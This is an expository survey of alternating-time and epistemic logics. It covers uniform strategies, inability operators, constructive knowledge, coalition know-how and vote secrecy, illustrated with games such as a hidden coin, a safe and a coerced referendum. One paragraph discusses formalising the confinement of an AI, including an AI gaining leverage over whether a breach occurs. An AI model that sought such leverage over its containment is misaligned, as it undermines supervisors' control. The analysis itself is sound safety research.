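When two sides move simultaneously, neither sees the other's move before choosing, so one side may be unable to ensure a goal that the other is unable to prevent. Alur and colleagues show this with a variant of their two-bit example, in which an environment replaces process b and can set its bit to 0 or 1 in every step. In the first model, the environment chooses independently of the other process. That process cannot ensure that the bits ever differ, and the environment cannot prevent them from differing. In the second model, the environment can also choose to copy the process's new bit or take the opposite value, so it can keep the bits equal forever. The two models have exactly the same paths, so a system's possible paths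 do not determine who can prevent what.

### Hiding a coin

If simultaneous moves matter only because of what each side can see, then hiding a move should have the same effect when the players take turns. Suppose one player, the hider, puts a coin under a cup, heads up or tails up. The other player, the guesser, then says "heads" or "tails" and wins if that is correct. The state after the hider's move is h or t, depending on the coin.

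| Guesser's strategy | Coin shows heads (h) | Coin shows tails (t) |
|---|---|---|
| say "heads" in both states | right | wrong |
| say "tails" in both states | wrong | right |
| say "heads" in h and "tails" in t | right | right |

With a glass cup, the guesser is sure to win by following the third strategy. With an opaque cup, the guesser cannot tell h from t and so can follow only strategies that give the same answer in both. Each of these may fail, so the guesser cannot guarantee a correct guess. The hider cannot prevent a correct guess either, because the guesser may say the right word whichever way up the coin is. Neither side can guarantee its goal, even though the moves alternate.

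ATL and ATEL let strategies depend on facts the agent cannot see, so they allow the third strategy for both the opaque cup and the glass one, and "the guesser can guess right" is true for both. To restore the gap between prevention and the others' inability, the logic must restrict agents to strategies they can follow using what they see. The proof that prevention implies the others' inability still holds under this restriction, because it needs only that the strategies of all the agents together produce one path. Keeping a secret means preventing, in the strong sense, somebody from knowing something. So a hider who cannot prevent a lucky guess may still be able to prevent the guesser from knowing, before the guess, which side is up.

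### What randomised strategies change

In *A Logic of Inability*, Wang compares the gap to a familiar fact in game theory, that some games have no value in pure strategies. A pure strategy is deterministic, like all the strategies considered so far. A randomised strategy assigns probabilities to the available actions, and the action is drawn at random according to them.

If player 1 tosses the coin in one round of matching pennies instead of choosing a side, the coins match with probability ½ whatever player 2 does. Player 2 can also hold the probability to ½ by tossing, whatever player 1 does. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player game with directly opposed interests has a value that one player can guarantee and the other can stop the first from exceeding. So determinacy returns when the claims concern probabilities. For any threshold p, either player 1 can make the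 probability of a match at least p, or player 2 can keep it below p.

If the game is repeated and player 1 tosses the coin in every round, the probability that the coins have not matched after k rounds is 1/2ᵏ, less than one in a thousand after ten rounds. The probability that they never match is 0, whatever player 2 does. But ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F match remains false under ATL's truth clause even with randomised strategies, because the clause requires success on every path. The path on which the coins always differ has probability 0 but is still possible. Randomising helps player 1 only if the claim changes from "on every path" to "with probability at least p".

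### Inability as a notion in its own right

Two papers from 2026 introduce an operator for inability. Both build on Coalition Logic and concern a single step. In *A Logic of Inability*, Wang defines "coalition C is unable to ensure φ" as ¬⟨⟨C⟩⟩X φ and works out which laws it obeys. The definition concerns the next state, so a coalition may be unable to ensure something that is true now. Three of the laws are easy to check on the carriage at position 0, where their converses also fail.

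| If a coalition is unable to ensure … | then … | Why the converse fails |
|---|---|---|
| φ | every part of the coalition is unable to ensure φ | Robot 1 alone cannot ensure position 0, but both robots together can. |
| φ | it is unable to ensure φ ∧ ψ | Robot 1 can ensure "not position 1" and can ensure "not position 2", but it cannot ensure both at once. |
| φ ∨ ψ | it is unable to ensure φ and unable to ensure ψ | Robot 1 cannot ensure position 0 and cannot ensure position 1, but by pushing it ensures that one of the two results. |

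Each law in the table follows from a corresponding law about ability. For instance, the first holds because a coalition keeps its abilities when it gains members. Wang also uses matching pennies to prove that a coalition's inability to ensure φ does not mean that the others can ensure ¬φ. There are two exceptions. If all the agents together cannot ensure φ, then φ is false in every possible next state, so the empty coalition counts as ensuring ¬φ. If the empty coalition cannot ensure φ, then all the agents together can ensure ¬φ. In both cases one side has no choices to make, so the other side's choices alone determine the outcome.

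A coalition that cannot ensure φ may still be able to prevent it. *Beyond Ability* therefore classifies a coalition's power over each statement φ by whether it can ensure φ and whether it can ensure ¬φ, and names the four possible combinations.

| Name | Can ensure φ | Can ensure ¬φ | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control | yes | yes | A dictator decides whether a law passes. |
| Positive determination | yes | no | Any one of several monitors can trigger an emergency shutdown, so each can cause it and none can rule it out. |
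| Adverse determination | no | yes | A member of a board that decides unanimously can block a motion but cannot pass it. |
| Full inability | no | no | A player in one round of matching pennies can ensure neither a match nor a mismatch. |

The division also limits how power can be shared between a coalition and all the other agents. If one side has full control, the other has full inability. If one side has positive determination, the other has either positive determination or full inability. If one side has adverse determination, the other has either adverse determination or full inability. Full inability on one side is compatible with anything on the other. Of the sixteen pairs, these rules allow nine. Only four of the nine are possible in determined games, where full inability on one side implies full control on the other, and positive or adverse determination on one side implies the same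 on the other. In each of the other five pairs, one side cannot ensure some outcome that the other cannot prevent.

If φ implies χ, χ implies ψ, and a coalition is fully unable with respect to both φ and ψ, then it is fully unable with respect to χ. For example, a bloc of voters may be able to ensure neither that a motion gets at least 60 votes nor that it gets fewer than 60. If the same is true for 40 votes, it is also true for 50, because ensuring at least 50 would ensure at least 40, and ensuring fewer than 50 would ensure fewer than 60.

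If a coalition is fully unable with respect to φ, so are all its subsets. This also gives a measure of resistance to collusion. Wang calls a system k-robust with respect to φ if every coalition of at most k agents is fully unable with respect to φ, and it is enough to check the coalitions of exactly k agents. If φ says that the coins match, matching pennies is 1-robust but not 2-robust, because the two players together can decide whether they match.

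### What the new operators add

Neither operator can express anything new. One can replace "unable to ensure φ" with a negated ability and "fully unable" with two negated abilities, and Wang proves that neither logic yields any new theorem in the old language. Deciding whether a formula of the second logic is true in some model is PSPACE-complete, as it is for Coalition Logic. The definition of full inability contains φ twice, so replacing ten nested uses of the operator produces more than a thousand copies of the innermost formula. The decision procedure avoids this growth by storing each subformula once.

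Wang argues that a definable notion can still deserve its own symbol, and gives the example of possibility, which logicians study although they can define it from necessity. The argument is reasonable but modest, because the laws of *A Logic of Inability* are already facts about Coalition Logic and the new symbol mainly collects them in one place. The four-fold division is more useful, because it requires whoever writes a specification to answer the second question, which a plain ¬⟨⟨C⟩⟩X φ leaves open.

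In an application to AI safety, *Beyond Ability* suggests that a system confining an AI should make the AI fully unable to determine whether a breach occurs, since an AI that could force "no breach" might use that power as leverage. But an AI that can avoid a breach by doing nothing has this power, and a designer would normally want it to. Full inability also does not rule out a breach, just as it does not rule out a match in matching pennies. Wang acknowledges that a breach remains possible and recommends also requiring that trusted supervisors can enforce safety. That requirement, ⟨⟨supervisors⟩⟩X ¬breach, is prevention in the strong sense. By the first proof in this section, it already implies that everyone else, including the AI, is unable to ensure a breach.

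Both logics also assume that an agent with a suitable action can use it. *A Logic of Inability* does not distinguish an agent who lacks an ability from one who has it without knowing it. The guesser in the game with the opaque cup therefore counts as able to guess right, because one of the two words is correct in each state.

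## Strategies that agents can follow with what they know

Van der Hoek and Wooldridge observe that Bob can open a safe if he knows the combination. But in ATEL he can also open it if he does not know it. An example from Schobbens's *Alternating-Time Logic with Imperfect Recall* (2004), with Bob in place of a bank robber, shows why. In state q0, Bob waits while a guard sets a one-digit code to 0 or 1. The next state is q1 if the code is 0 and q2 if it is 1, and Bob cannot tell these two states apart. He then types one digit. The right digit opens the safe and the wrong one sets off an alarm.

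In *Some Remarks on Alternating Temporal Epistemic Logic*, Jamroga (2003) identified a problem with ATEL: an agent's strategy may depend on facts the agent cannot see. One such strategy makes Bob wait in q0, type 0 in q1 and type 1 in q2. It opens the safe whatever the guard does, so ⟨⟨Bob⟩⟩F open is true at q0. Adding a knowledge operator does not solve this problem, because Bob recognises q0 and so K_Bob⟨⟨Bob⟩⟩F open is also true there in ATEL.

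### Uniform strategies

The usual remedy is to allow only uniform strategies, which pick the same action in situations that the agent cannot tell apart:

- A memoryless strategy s_a is uniform if s_a(q) = s_a(q′) whenever q ∼a q′.
- A perfect-recall strategy s_a is uniform if s_a(h) = s_a(h′) whenever the histories h and h′ look the same to a, which requires them to have the same length.

Game theorists define strategies for games with hidden information the same way, as functions from a player's observations to actions. Bob can follow "wait, then type 0" or "wait, then type 1", and the guard can defeat either by setting the other code. So ⟨⟨Bob⟩⟩F open is now false at q0. Memory does not help him, because the histories q0q1 and q0q2 also look the same to him.

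A joint strategy is uniform if each member's part is uniform for that member. The members do not share observations while they carry it out. Only the coalition's strategy has to be uniform. The other agents may do anything, including things they would do only by luck or if they knew the coalition's strategy.

Requiring uniform strategies makes the coercer in the referendum weaker. Bulling, Jamroga and Popovici, in *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities*, describe successful coercion as ensuring that, once the election is over, the coercer has punished the voter if and only if she did not vote for his candidate. In ATEL he can do this even if she refuses to show him proof, because his strategy can punish her in the state where she disobeyed and spare her in the state where she obeyed. These two states look the same to him, so no uniform strategy does both. Punishing everyone who brings no proof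 also fails, because it punishes voters who obeyed him but brought none.

### The same actions in states that look the same

Uniformity makes sense only if an agent has the same actions in states it cannot tell apart. If the keypad had a 0 key only when the code was 0, Bob could tell from the keys whether the code was 0. Ågotnes (2006), in *Action and Knowledge in Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, showed with two small models that the ATEL schema ⟨⟨a⟩⟩γ ↔ K_a⟨⟨a⟩⟩γ, "a can achieve γ exactly when a knows that it can", does not capture this condition. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge had suggested that it does.

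His first model has two states, which agent a cannot tell apart, and each leads only to itself. Every agent has one action, the same in both states, so the condition holds. The fact p is true only in the first state. Since the state never changes, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X p is also true only there, so a does not know it and the schema fails.

In the second model, agent a cannot tell two states apart. Both lead to a third state, and the same facts are true in all three. The agent has only the action "left" in the first state and only "right" in the second, so the condition fails. But every ATEL formula has the same truth value in both states, so the schema holds.

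The second model also suggests why no other ATEL formula would do better. If the modeller renames "right" as "left", the condition holds, but no outcome changes. ATEL formulas concern outcomes and knowledge, so the same formulas are true as before. Ågotnes proves that ATEL cannot express the condition and proposes an extension, ATEL-A, whose operators can name actions, so that one can write "if a does α, then φ will be true next". Model checking for ATEL-A stays tractable. Most other work instead builds the condition into the definition of the model.

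### What agents see and what they remember

Schobbens defined four versions of ATL by independently varying what agents see and what they remember. Agents have either perfect information (I) or imperfect information (i), and either perfect recall (R) or no recall beyond the current state (r).

Jamroga compares the versions using a shooting gallery as an example. A rubber duck is in one of two cells, left or right, and the man in front of them does not know which. He can shoot left, shoot right, or look into the cells and then return to his place. Suppose he has only one shot.

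| Version | A strategy depends on | Must it be uniform? | Can he hit the duck with his next action? | Can he hit it eventually? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATL_IR | the whole history | no | yes | yes |
| ATL_Ir | the current state | no | yes | yes |
| ATL_iR | the whole history | yes | no | yes |
| ATL_ir | the current state | yes | no | no |

With perfect information, the man shoots at the duck. With imperfect information and perfect recall, he looks, returns to his place and shoots where he saw it. Without memory, he can't tell one visit to the cells from another, so he must always shoot left, always shoot right or keep looking forever. Memory makes no difference to ability in ATL with perfect information, but in this example the man needs it to succeed. ATL_ir is the simplest version with imperfect information, and adding knowledge operators to it gives ATLK, which Tabatabaei and Jamroga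 use for their voter and coercer.

### Objective and subjective ability

The table assumes that the man must be sure of his strategy. But if the duck is in the left cell, then "shoot left whatever you see" is a uniform strategy that hits it. The man could carry it out if somebody told him to, although he could not pick it out himself. So there are two ways of defining what a coalition can achieve with uniform strategies:

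- **Objective ability:** A has a uniform joint strategy under which γ is true on every path from the actual state q.
- **Subjective ability:** A has a uniform joint strategy under which γ is true on every path from q and from every other state that some member of A cannot tell from q.

Subjective ability implies objective ability. For a goal in the next state, objective ability does not depend on what the agents can see. The coalition needs one joint action that works from the actual state, and it can extend that action to a uniform strategy by choosing the same action in every other state. So in the game with the opaque cup, once the coin is down, the guesser has the objective but not the subjective ability to say the right word.

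Once the guard has set a safe's code, every burglar who can reach the keypad has the objective ability to open the safe, because typing that code is a uniform strategy. A designer who tried to rule out this objective ability would have to reject every safe with a code. Ruling out subjective ability is more sensible, but it allows lucky guesses. Jamroga remarks that a realistic code would have about twenty binary digits instead of one. This cuts the chance of a lucky guess from one half to about one in a million, but the burglar has the same abilities in the logic either way.

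### Laws that fail

Anything that holds in every model under uniform strategies also holds in ATL, because perfect information is the special case in which every agent can tell all states apart. But some laws of ATL no longer hold, including the one behind its fixpoint algorithm:

- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ ↔ φ ∨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ

Under objective ability, it is not always true that a coalition can eventually achieve φ exactly when φ is true now or the coalition can move to a state from which it can eventually achieve φ. Bob's safe is a counterexample. In q1 he has a uniform strategy that opens the safe, "type 0", and in q2 he has another, "type 1". So by waiting in q0 for the guard to set the code, he can make sure that he will be able to open the safe. But no uniform strategy opens the safe from q0. Jamroga and Ågotnes remark in *Constructive Knowledge* that the robber has no strategy at first, but needs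 only to wait and "he will magically get one".

The law also fails under subjective ability for agents without memory. The man in the gallery can look into the cells, and while he is looking he sees the duck and has a strategy that is sure to hit it. But he has no such strategy when he is standing in front of the cells, because if he looks from there under a memoryless strategy, he must look again every time he comes back.

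The fixpoint algorithm chooses an action separately for each state and relies on these choices combining into one strategy. For Bob it would add q1 and q2 to the set of winning states and then q0, although the actions that win from q1 and q2 cannot belong to the same uniform strategy. An algorithm for uniform strategies must check whole strategies instead. The corresponding laws for G and U also fail.

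The law that all the agents together can reach whatever some path reaches, ¬⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬φ → ⟨⟨N⟩⟩F φ, also fails. The man without memory is the only agent in the gallery, and he hits the duck on some paths, but he has no strategy that he can be sure will hit it. The law holds again if only objective ability is required and the agents have perfect recall, because they can then count their steps and so follow any path in the model.

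Perfect recall causes a problem when one ability operator occurs inside another. The standard definition evaluates the inner operator at a state and ignores how play reached it. So after the man has looked into the cells and returned, it is still false that he can hit the duck with his next shot, as if he had forgotten what he saw. Bulling and colleagues evaluate formulas at histories instead, which gives the expected answer. They prove that this changes a great deal under subjective ability but nothing under perfect information or objective ability. Evaluating at histories also fixes a second problem, where an agent knows a strategy that makes p true in the next step, follows it, and then does not know that p is true. This could happen to someone who switches off a light in another room and remembers only what the current state looks like.

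### Knowing that a strategy exists and knowing which one

Suppose the guard has set the code to 0 and gone to lunch. Bob knows that some strategy will open the safe, since for each possible code there is one that works. He does not know which strategy it is. The difference lies in the order of the quantifiers:

- **Bob knows that he has a strategy:** for every state that he considers possible, there is a uniform strategy that succeeds from it.
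- **Bob knows of one strategy that it works:** there is a uniform strategy that succeeds from every state that he considers possible.

If ⟨⟨Bob⟩⟩ stands for objective ability, K_Bob⟨⟨Bob⟩⟩F open means only that Bob knows he has some strategy that works, not that he knows which one. It is true because ⟨⟨Bob⟩⟩F open holds in both q1 and q2, though with a different strategy in each. If ⟨⟨Bob⟩⟩ stands for subjective ability, ⟨⟨Bob⟩⟩F open already means that he knows which strategy works, so adding K_Bob changes nothing. One can then no longer express that he has a strategy without knowing which.

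Philosophers call the first kind of knowledge *de dicto* and the second *de re*. A detective who knows that somebody committed the murder has knowledge *de dicto*, and one who knows who did it has knowledge *de re*. Jamroga links the distinction to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's contrast between knowing that and knowing how. In artificial intelligence, the distinction goes back to Robert Moore, who defined an agent as able to achieve a goal if it knows of an action that will achieve the goal, or of one after which it will be able to achieve the goal. The second clause lets the agent work out later steps along the way. For example, an author can promise to finish a book by the end of the month without knowing every sentence in advance.

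Jamroga and Ågotnes distinguish four levels of ability, each of which implies the ones before it. Changing what Bob knows about the safe separates all four:

| Situation | Some function from states to actions opens the safe | A uniform strategy opens it | Bob knows that a uniform strategy opens it | Bob knows which uniform strategy opens it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The guard has not yet set the code | yes | no | no | no |
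| The code is set and the lock works, but for all Bob knows it is jammed | yes | yes | no | no |
| The code is set and Bob knows that the lock works | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Bob has also seen the code | yes | yes | yes | yes |

ATEL can express only the first level, which is the least useful of the four for deciding whether the money is safe.

### Constructive knowledge

Jamroga and Ågotnes wanted a logic in which one can express every level by combining an operator for knowledge with an operator for ability. The difficulty is that K_a⟨⟨a⟩⟩ checks the possible states one by one, while knowing how to act requires a single strategy for all of them. Their solution, Constructive Strategic Logic, evaluates formulas at sets of states. Let Q be such a set. The main clauses are:

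- A basic fact p is true at Q if p is true at every state in Q.
- ¬φ is true at Q if φ is not true at Q.
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ is true at Q if A has **one** uniform joint strategy under which γ is true on every path from every state in Q.
- 𝕂_a φ, "a constructively knows φ", is true at Q if φ is true at the set of all states that a cannot tell from some state in Q.

A formula is true at a state q if it is true at the set {q}. The operators 𝔼_A, 𝔻_A and ℂ_A for mutual, distributed and common constructive knowledge work like 𝕂_a, but each uses the links for its kind of group knowledge. The term "constructive" comes from constructivism in mathematics, which holds that proving that an object exists requires constructing it, and the object here is a strategy.

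Evaluating 𝕂_Bob⟨⟨Bob⟩⟩F open at q1 means replacing {q1} with {q1, q2} and then looking for a uniform strategy that succeeds from both states. "Type 0" fails from q2 and "type 1" fails from q1, so the formula is false. The formula with ordinary knowledge, K_Bob⟨⟨Bob⟩⟩F open, is true, and ⟨⟨Bob⟩⟩F open, with no knowledge operator, expresses objective ability. The language can therefore express the last three levels separately.

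Ordinary knowledge is a special case, because K_a φ is equivalent to 𝕂_a⟨⟨∅⟩⟩φ U φ. The formula φ U φ is true on a path exactly when φ is true at its first state, so ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩φ U φ checks φ at each state of the set separately.

Because of this flexibility, constructive knowledge does not always behave like knowledge. Suppose a light is on, but for all Bob knows it is off. Then "on" is false at some state he considers possible, so by the clause for negation "not on" is true at the set of all such states. Bob therefore "constructively knows" that the light is not on, although it is on. Jamroga and Ågotnes show that this cannot happen when the operator comes directly before an ability, as in 𝕂_a⟨⟨B⟩⟩γ, which always implies ⟨⟨B⟩⟩γ. This is also the only position in which the operator has a natural reading.

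The agents who work out a strategy need not be the ones who carry it out. In an example by Jamroga, a company wants to start production in a market that cycles through three periods. Any production fails in the first period, and a different kind succeeds in each of the other two. The company cannot tell the periods apart. One expert recognises only the third period and another only the first. In the second period, neither expert alone can recommend a strategy, but by pooling their knowledge they can identify the period. So 𝔻_{1,2}⟨⟨company⟩⟩F success is true, but 𝕂₁⟨⟨company⟩⟩F success and 𝕂₂⟨⟨company⟩⟩F success are both false. In the first period, the experts can only advise the company to wait and ask them again.

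### What a coalition must know together

For one agent, knowing how to act is a single notion, but the members of a coalition can know a joint strategy in several ways. Jamroga and Ågotnes show this with two robots that play a card game as partners. The deck has an ace, a king and a queen. The ace normally beats the other two cards, and the king beats the queen. Each robot gets one card and sees only its own. Robot a can then swap its card for the one left over, and at the same moment robot b can change the rules so that a queen beats an ace. The partners win if a's card beats b's.

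For every deal there is a pair of moves that wins, but no uniform joint strategy wins on all deals. If robot a has the queen, it must swap when b has the king and keep its card when b has the ace. What the robots know about a winning strategy depends on the deal:

| Who knows of a joint strategy that it wins? | a has the ace, b the queen | a has the queen, b the king |
|---|---|---|
| the two robots, if they pool what they know | yes | yes |
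| robot a alone | yes | no |
| robot b alone | yes | yes |
| both robots, of the same strategy (mutual knowledge) | yes | no |
| both robots, as common knowledge | no | no |

On the first deal, the strategy "a keeps its card and b leaves the rules alone" wins on every deal that either robot considers possible, but it is not common knowledge that the strategy wins. As far as a knows, b may have the king. If b had the king, it would consider it possible that a has the queen, and repeating this reasoning eventually brings in all six deals. On the second deal, b knows that a should swap its card if it is the queen and keep it if it is the ace, so b could tell a what to do if the game let them talk.

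ATL_ir requires mutual knowledge: the joint strategy must succeed from every state that any member considers possible. A coalition can therefore lose an ability by gaining a member. Suppose a shuffler puts a ball under the left shell or the right shell, or hides it in his pocket. The first guesser sees where the ball goes and may pick a shell. The second doesn't see where it goes and takes no action. If the ball is under the left shell, the first guesser can win alone. The two guessers together cannot, because the second considers it possible that the ball is in the pocket, and no strategy wins from that state.

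*Knowledge Sharing in Coalitions* (Jiang, Zhang and Perrussel, 2015) raises this objection using a game without the pocket, but the objection does not apply to that game. The first guesser can follow the strategy "pick the shell with the ball", which wins from both states that the second guesser considers possible, so the two guessers keep the ability. The objection is still sound, as the version with the pocket shows. Under objective ability the problem does not arise, because only the actual state counts.

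### Doing one's part and failing

Common knowledge that a joint strategy works may not be enough for a coalition to succeed. Hawke, in *The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games*, considers two agents who each choose 0 or 1 and who succeed if they choose the same number. They know the current state and the rules, and both want to succeed. It is common knowledge that "both choose 0" and "both choose 1" are winning joint strategies, but the agents fail if one follows the first and the other follows the second. The formula ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩X success is still true in Coalition Logic and in all four versions of ATL, because a winning joint strategy exists. Hawke concludes that these logics implicitly assume that the members of a coalition can communicate.

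Jamroga notes that the members can coordinate by agreeing on a fixed order of all their joint strategies before play begins, then always following the highest-ranked one that works. This requires common knowledge of which strategies work. With only mutual knowledge, each member would choose from its own list of strategies it knows to work, and the lists may differ.

Hawke instead defines a second operator, ((1,2))φ, for what the two agents can achieve in the next step without communicating. He assumes that neither agent will choose an action that makes φ impossible. The formula ((1,2))φ is true if the two could achieve φ by communicating and, in addition, one of them has an action that leads to φ together with every action of the other that does not make φ impossible. Three games show how this works:

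| The two agents succeed if they choose | With communication | Without communication | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same number | yes | no | either number may be the wrong one |
| anything except 1 and 1 | yes | yes | choosing 0 always works |
| 0 and 0 | yes | yes | choosing 1 would rule out success, so neither does |

Two of Pauly's laws, monotonicity and superadditivity, fail for the new operator. Monotonicity fails because the agents can achieve "both choose 0" but not the weaker goal "both choose the same number", which gives them two options and no way to pick between them. For superadditivity, suppose ψ₁ is true unless agent 1 chooses 0 and agent 2 chooses 1, and ψ₂ is true unless agent 1 chooses 1 and agent 2 chooses 0. Agent 1 can ensure ψ₁ by choosing 1, and agent 2 can ensure ψ₂ by choosing 1. But ψ₁ ∧ ψ₂ is true only if they choose the same number, so they cannot achieve it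 without communicating.

People often solve coordination problems because one option stands out, as Thomas Schelling argued in 1960. Hawke does not model this. He defines the operator only for two players because the obvious extension to three gives wrong answers.

### Know-how and pooled knowledge

Other logics take the opposite course and assume that the members of a coalition share everything they know. Naumov and Tao (2017), in *Strategic Coalitions with Perfect Recall*, use an operator H_A, which means that coalition A knows how to bring about a result in one step. An individual remembers the states it observed and its own past actions, and a coalition acts on its distributed knowledge. The clause is:

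- H_A φ is true at history h if A has **one** joint action such that, **for every** history h′ that looks the same as h to the coalition, and whatever the other agents do, φ is true after the next step from h′.

In one example, three agents each vote 0 or 1, and the majority decides the next state. Two of them form a majority, but neither alone knows which vote leads to the goal, because one cannot tell the current state from a second state and the other cannot tell it from a third. By pooling what they know, they can rule out both of those states, so the coalition knows how to reach the goal.

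Writing D_A for distributed knowledge in A, the laws of this logic include:

- **Introspection:** H_A φ → D_A H_A φ. A coalition that knows how to achieve φ knows that it does, because the same joint action works in every history that it considers possible.
- **Cooperation:** if A and B have no members in common, then H_A(φ → ψ) and H_B φ together imply H_{A∪B} ψ. This is a form of superadditivity, and it survives here because the larger coalition sees at least as much as either part.
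- **Perfect recall:** if A is part of a non-empty coalition B, then H_A φ → H_A D_B φ. Once A has acted, B remembers what A did and can infer that φ is true.

The third law rules out cases where an agent switches off a light and then does not know that it is off. Naumov and Tao prove that their axioms yield every formula that is true in all models, and that this law is the only one they need to add for perfect recall. An agent can also gain know-how by acting. In one of their models, an agent cannot tell apart two states that require different actions to reach the goal. But she can start with an action that is certain to lead to one of them, and if she remembers taking it, she knows what to do next.

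Jiang and colleagues extend the idea to goals that take many steps. In their version of ATL, a member may act differently after two histories if anyone in the coalition can tell them apart, and the joint strategy must succeed from every history that the coalition as a whole considers possible. If one guesser sees the ball and only the other can pick a shell, the two can win together in this logic, but not in ATL_iR or ATL_ir. Coalitions keep their abilities when they gain members, and superadditivity holds again. Pooling knowledge also makes some otherwise undecidable model-checking problems decidable.

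### Pooling needs a channel

The main objection to relying on distributed knowledge is that the model gives the members no way to pool what they know. The guesser who picks the shell needs to hear from the one who saw the ball, but no action in the model sends a message and no state records that one has arrived. Jamroga describes distributed knowledge of a strategy as "epistemic potential", which the agents can use only if they have some means of communication. The robots with the carriage cannot communicate, so at position 0 they have only this potential.

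*Unattainability of Common Knowledge in Asymmetric Games with Imperfect Information* (Farestam and Gurov, 2025) studies an extreme case with two agents. One can act but sees nothing, and the other sees the whole state but can neither act nor observe what the first one does. Farestam and Gurov prove that the two agents can never gain common knowledge of the current state. If a logic lets this pair pool its knowledge, the pair can do whatever the first agent could do if it saw the whole state, even though the first agent never learns anything the second one sees.

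A related objection is that a coalition that pools everything its members know is effectively a single agent. Jamroga reports that one can translate ATL with pooled coalitions into a version that mentions only individual agents, without changing which statements are true, and he calls such coalitions "single agents in disguise". This makes the logic simpler, but it no longer describes how agents with different information manage to act together, as it was meant to.

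A modeller can avoid both objections by representing communication explicitly, with actions for sending messages and states in which the messages have arrived. *Constructive Knowledge* and the know-how logics are more convenient when such a model would be too large or when nobody knows in advance how the agents will communicate. If several coercers might collude, it is safer to assume that they pool what they know, because they may find a channel that the model leaves out. But when a rescue depends on a team of robots, the safer assumption is that each robot knows only what it has observed or what the others have told it.

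## Knowledge as the goal: learning, informing and keeping secrets

A strategy depends on what agents know, and its goal can also be to change or preserve what somebody knows. Each common goal of this kind has a formula that combines the coalition operator with knowledge operators. In the table, a, b and c are agents, and A and B are groups.

| Goal | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a learns whether φ | ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F (K_a φ ∨ K_a ¬φ) | A worker finds out whether the coffee machine makes good espresso. |
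| a makes b know φ | ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F K_b φ | A sender gets a message through to a receiver. |
| A makes φ common knowledge in B | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F C_B φ | The father tells both children together that at least one of them is muddy. |
| a keeps b ignorant for good | ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G ¬(K_b φ ∨ K_b ¬φ) | A patient makes sure that her employer never learns whether she is ill. |
| a informs b and keeps c ignorant | ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(F K_b φ ∧ G ¬(K_c φ ∨ K_c ¬φ)) | A user shares a post with friends, and outsiders never learn what it says. |

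Tabatabaei and Jamroga's espresso example shows why the "or" must stand inside the coalition operator. Before tasting the coffee, the worker can make sure that he will know whether it is good. He cannot make sure that he will know that it is good, because it may be bad, or that he will know that it is bad, because it may be good. Similarly, to keep a vote secret, the coercer must know neither that the voter voted for the proposal nor that she voted against it. If she ensures only G ¬K_c V_A, the coercer may still find out that she voted against it.

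In *Cooperation, Knowledge, and Time*, van der Hoek and Wooldridge express the ability to inform somebody with the formula K_a φ → ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F K_b φ, which means that if a knows φ, then a can make b know it too. An agent can also pass on information without having it, as when Alice hands Bob a sealed letter and only he learns what it says.

The last goal in the table requires a single strategy that both informs one agent and keeps another ignorant. On a website without privacy settings, a user can inform her friends by publishing a post or keep outsiders ignorant by publishing nothing, but she cannot do both. So ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F K_b φ ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G ¬K_c φ is true, although she cannot share a secret with only her friends. Tabatabaei and Jamroga's formula for a friends-only post requires only that outsiders stay ignorant, not that the friends learn anything.

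Logicians often define a secret of agent a as a fact that only a knows. On this definition, anything that only one person happens to know is a secret, such as what she had for breakfast. *A Logic of Secrecy on Simplicial Models* (Wang 2026) adds to the model a list of the facts that count as secrets for each agent in each of its local states. Agent a has the secret φ if a knows φ and φ is on a's list for its current local state. A condition on the lists ensures that no other agent knows whether φ is true.

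### Secret at one moment, or from then on

In ATL, every temporal operator must come directly after a coalition operator. ATL* drops this rule, so a single coalition operator can govern any combination of temporal operators. The table's last formula needs ATL*, and so does the usual way of saying that a vote stays secret. Write "secret" for ¬(K_c V_A ∨ K_c ¬V_A), meaning that the coercer does not know whether V_A is true, and compare:

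- ⟨⟨v⟩⟩F (Voted ∧ V_A ∧ secret): the voter can vote for proposal A, and at some moment afterwards the coercer does not know how she voted.
- ⟨⟨v⟩⟩F (Voted ∧ V_A ∧ G secret): the voter can vote for proposal A, and from some moment afterwards the coercer never knows how she voted.

If an official publishes all the ballots the next morning, the vote is secret at one moment but does not stay secret. Tabatabaei and Jamroga use the stronger formula, which requires secrecy from some moment on. They present it as a formula of ATLK, but their grammar does not allow G inside F without its own coalition operator.

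Replacing G with ⟨⟨v⟩⟩G turns the formula into one of ATLK, but this can change the meaning, because the inner operator lets the voter choose a new strategy after she has voted. Suppose a voting machine records a vote at the first press of a button and displays it to everyone at the second, without ever showing the voter that a press has registered. A voter with no memory must either press every time or never press, so no single strategy both casts her vote and keeps it secret. But once she has voted, the strategy of never pressing keeps the vote secret, so the ATLK formula is true under objective ability. The choice of formula also affects which tools can check it. He and colleagues note that MCMAS supports ATL with uniform memoryless strategies but not the corresponding version of ATL*.

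### The referendum, state by state

In Tabatabaei and Jamroga's referendum, a vote for proposal A leads from s0 to s1 and a vote against it leads to s2, and the coercer cannot tell s1 from s2. Let the state stay the same while she waits, and let nothing change after she has voted. Coercion resistance is then the conjunction of two claims:

```
<<v>>F (Voted and V_A and G secret)   and   <<v>>F (Voted and not V_A and G secret)
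```

To check it, one first works out what the coercer knows in each state.

| State | V_A | States the coercer considers possible | K_c V_A | K_c ¬V_A | secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | false | s0 | false | true | false |
| s1 | true | s1, s2 | false | false | true |
| s2 | false | s1, s2 | false | false | true |

1. The system never leaves s1 or s2, and "secret" is true in both, so G secret is true from either state onwards.
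2. The strategy "vote for A, then do nothing" produces the single path s0, s1, s1, and so on, because the coercer can only do nothing. At s1, Voted, V_A and G secret are all true, so the first claim holds.
3. The strategy "vote against A, then do nothing" produces the path s0, s2, s2, and so on, which makes the second claim true.

If the coercer could tell s1 from s2, "secret" would be false in every state and both claims would fail.

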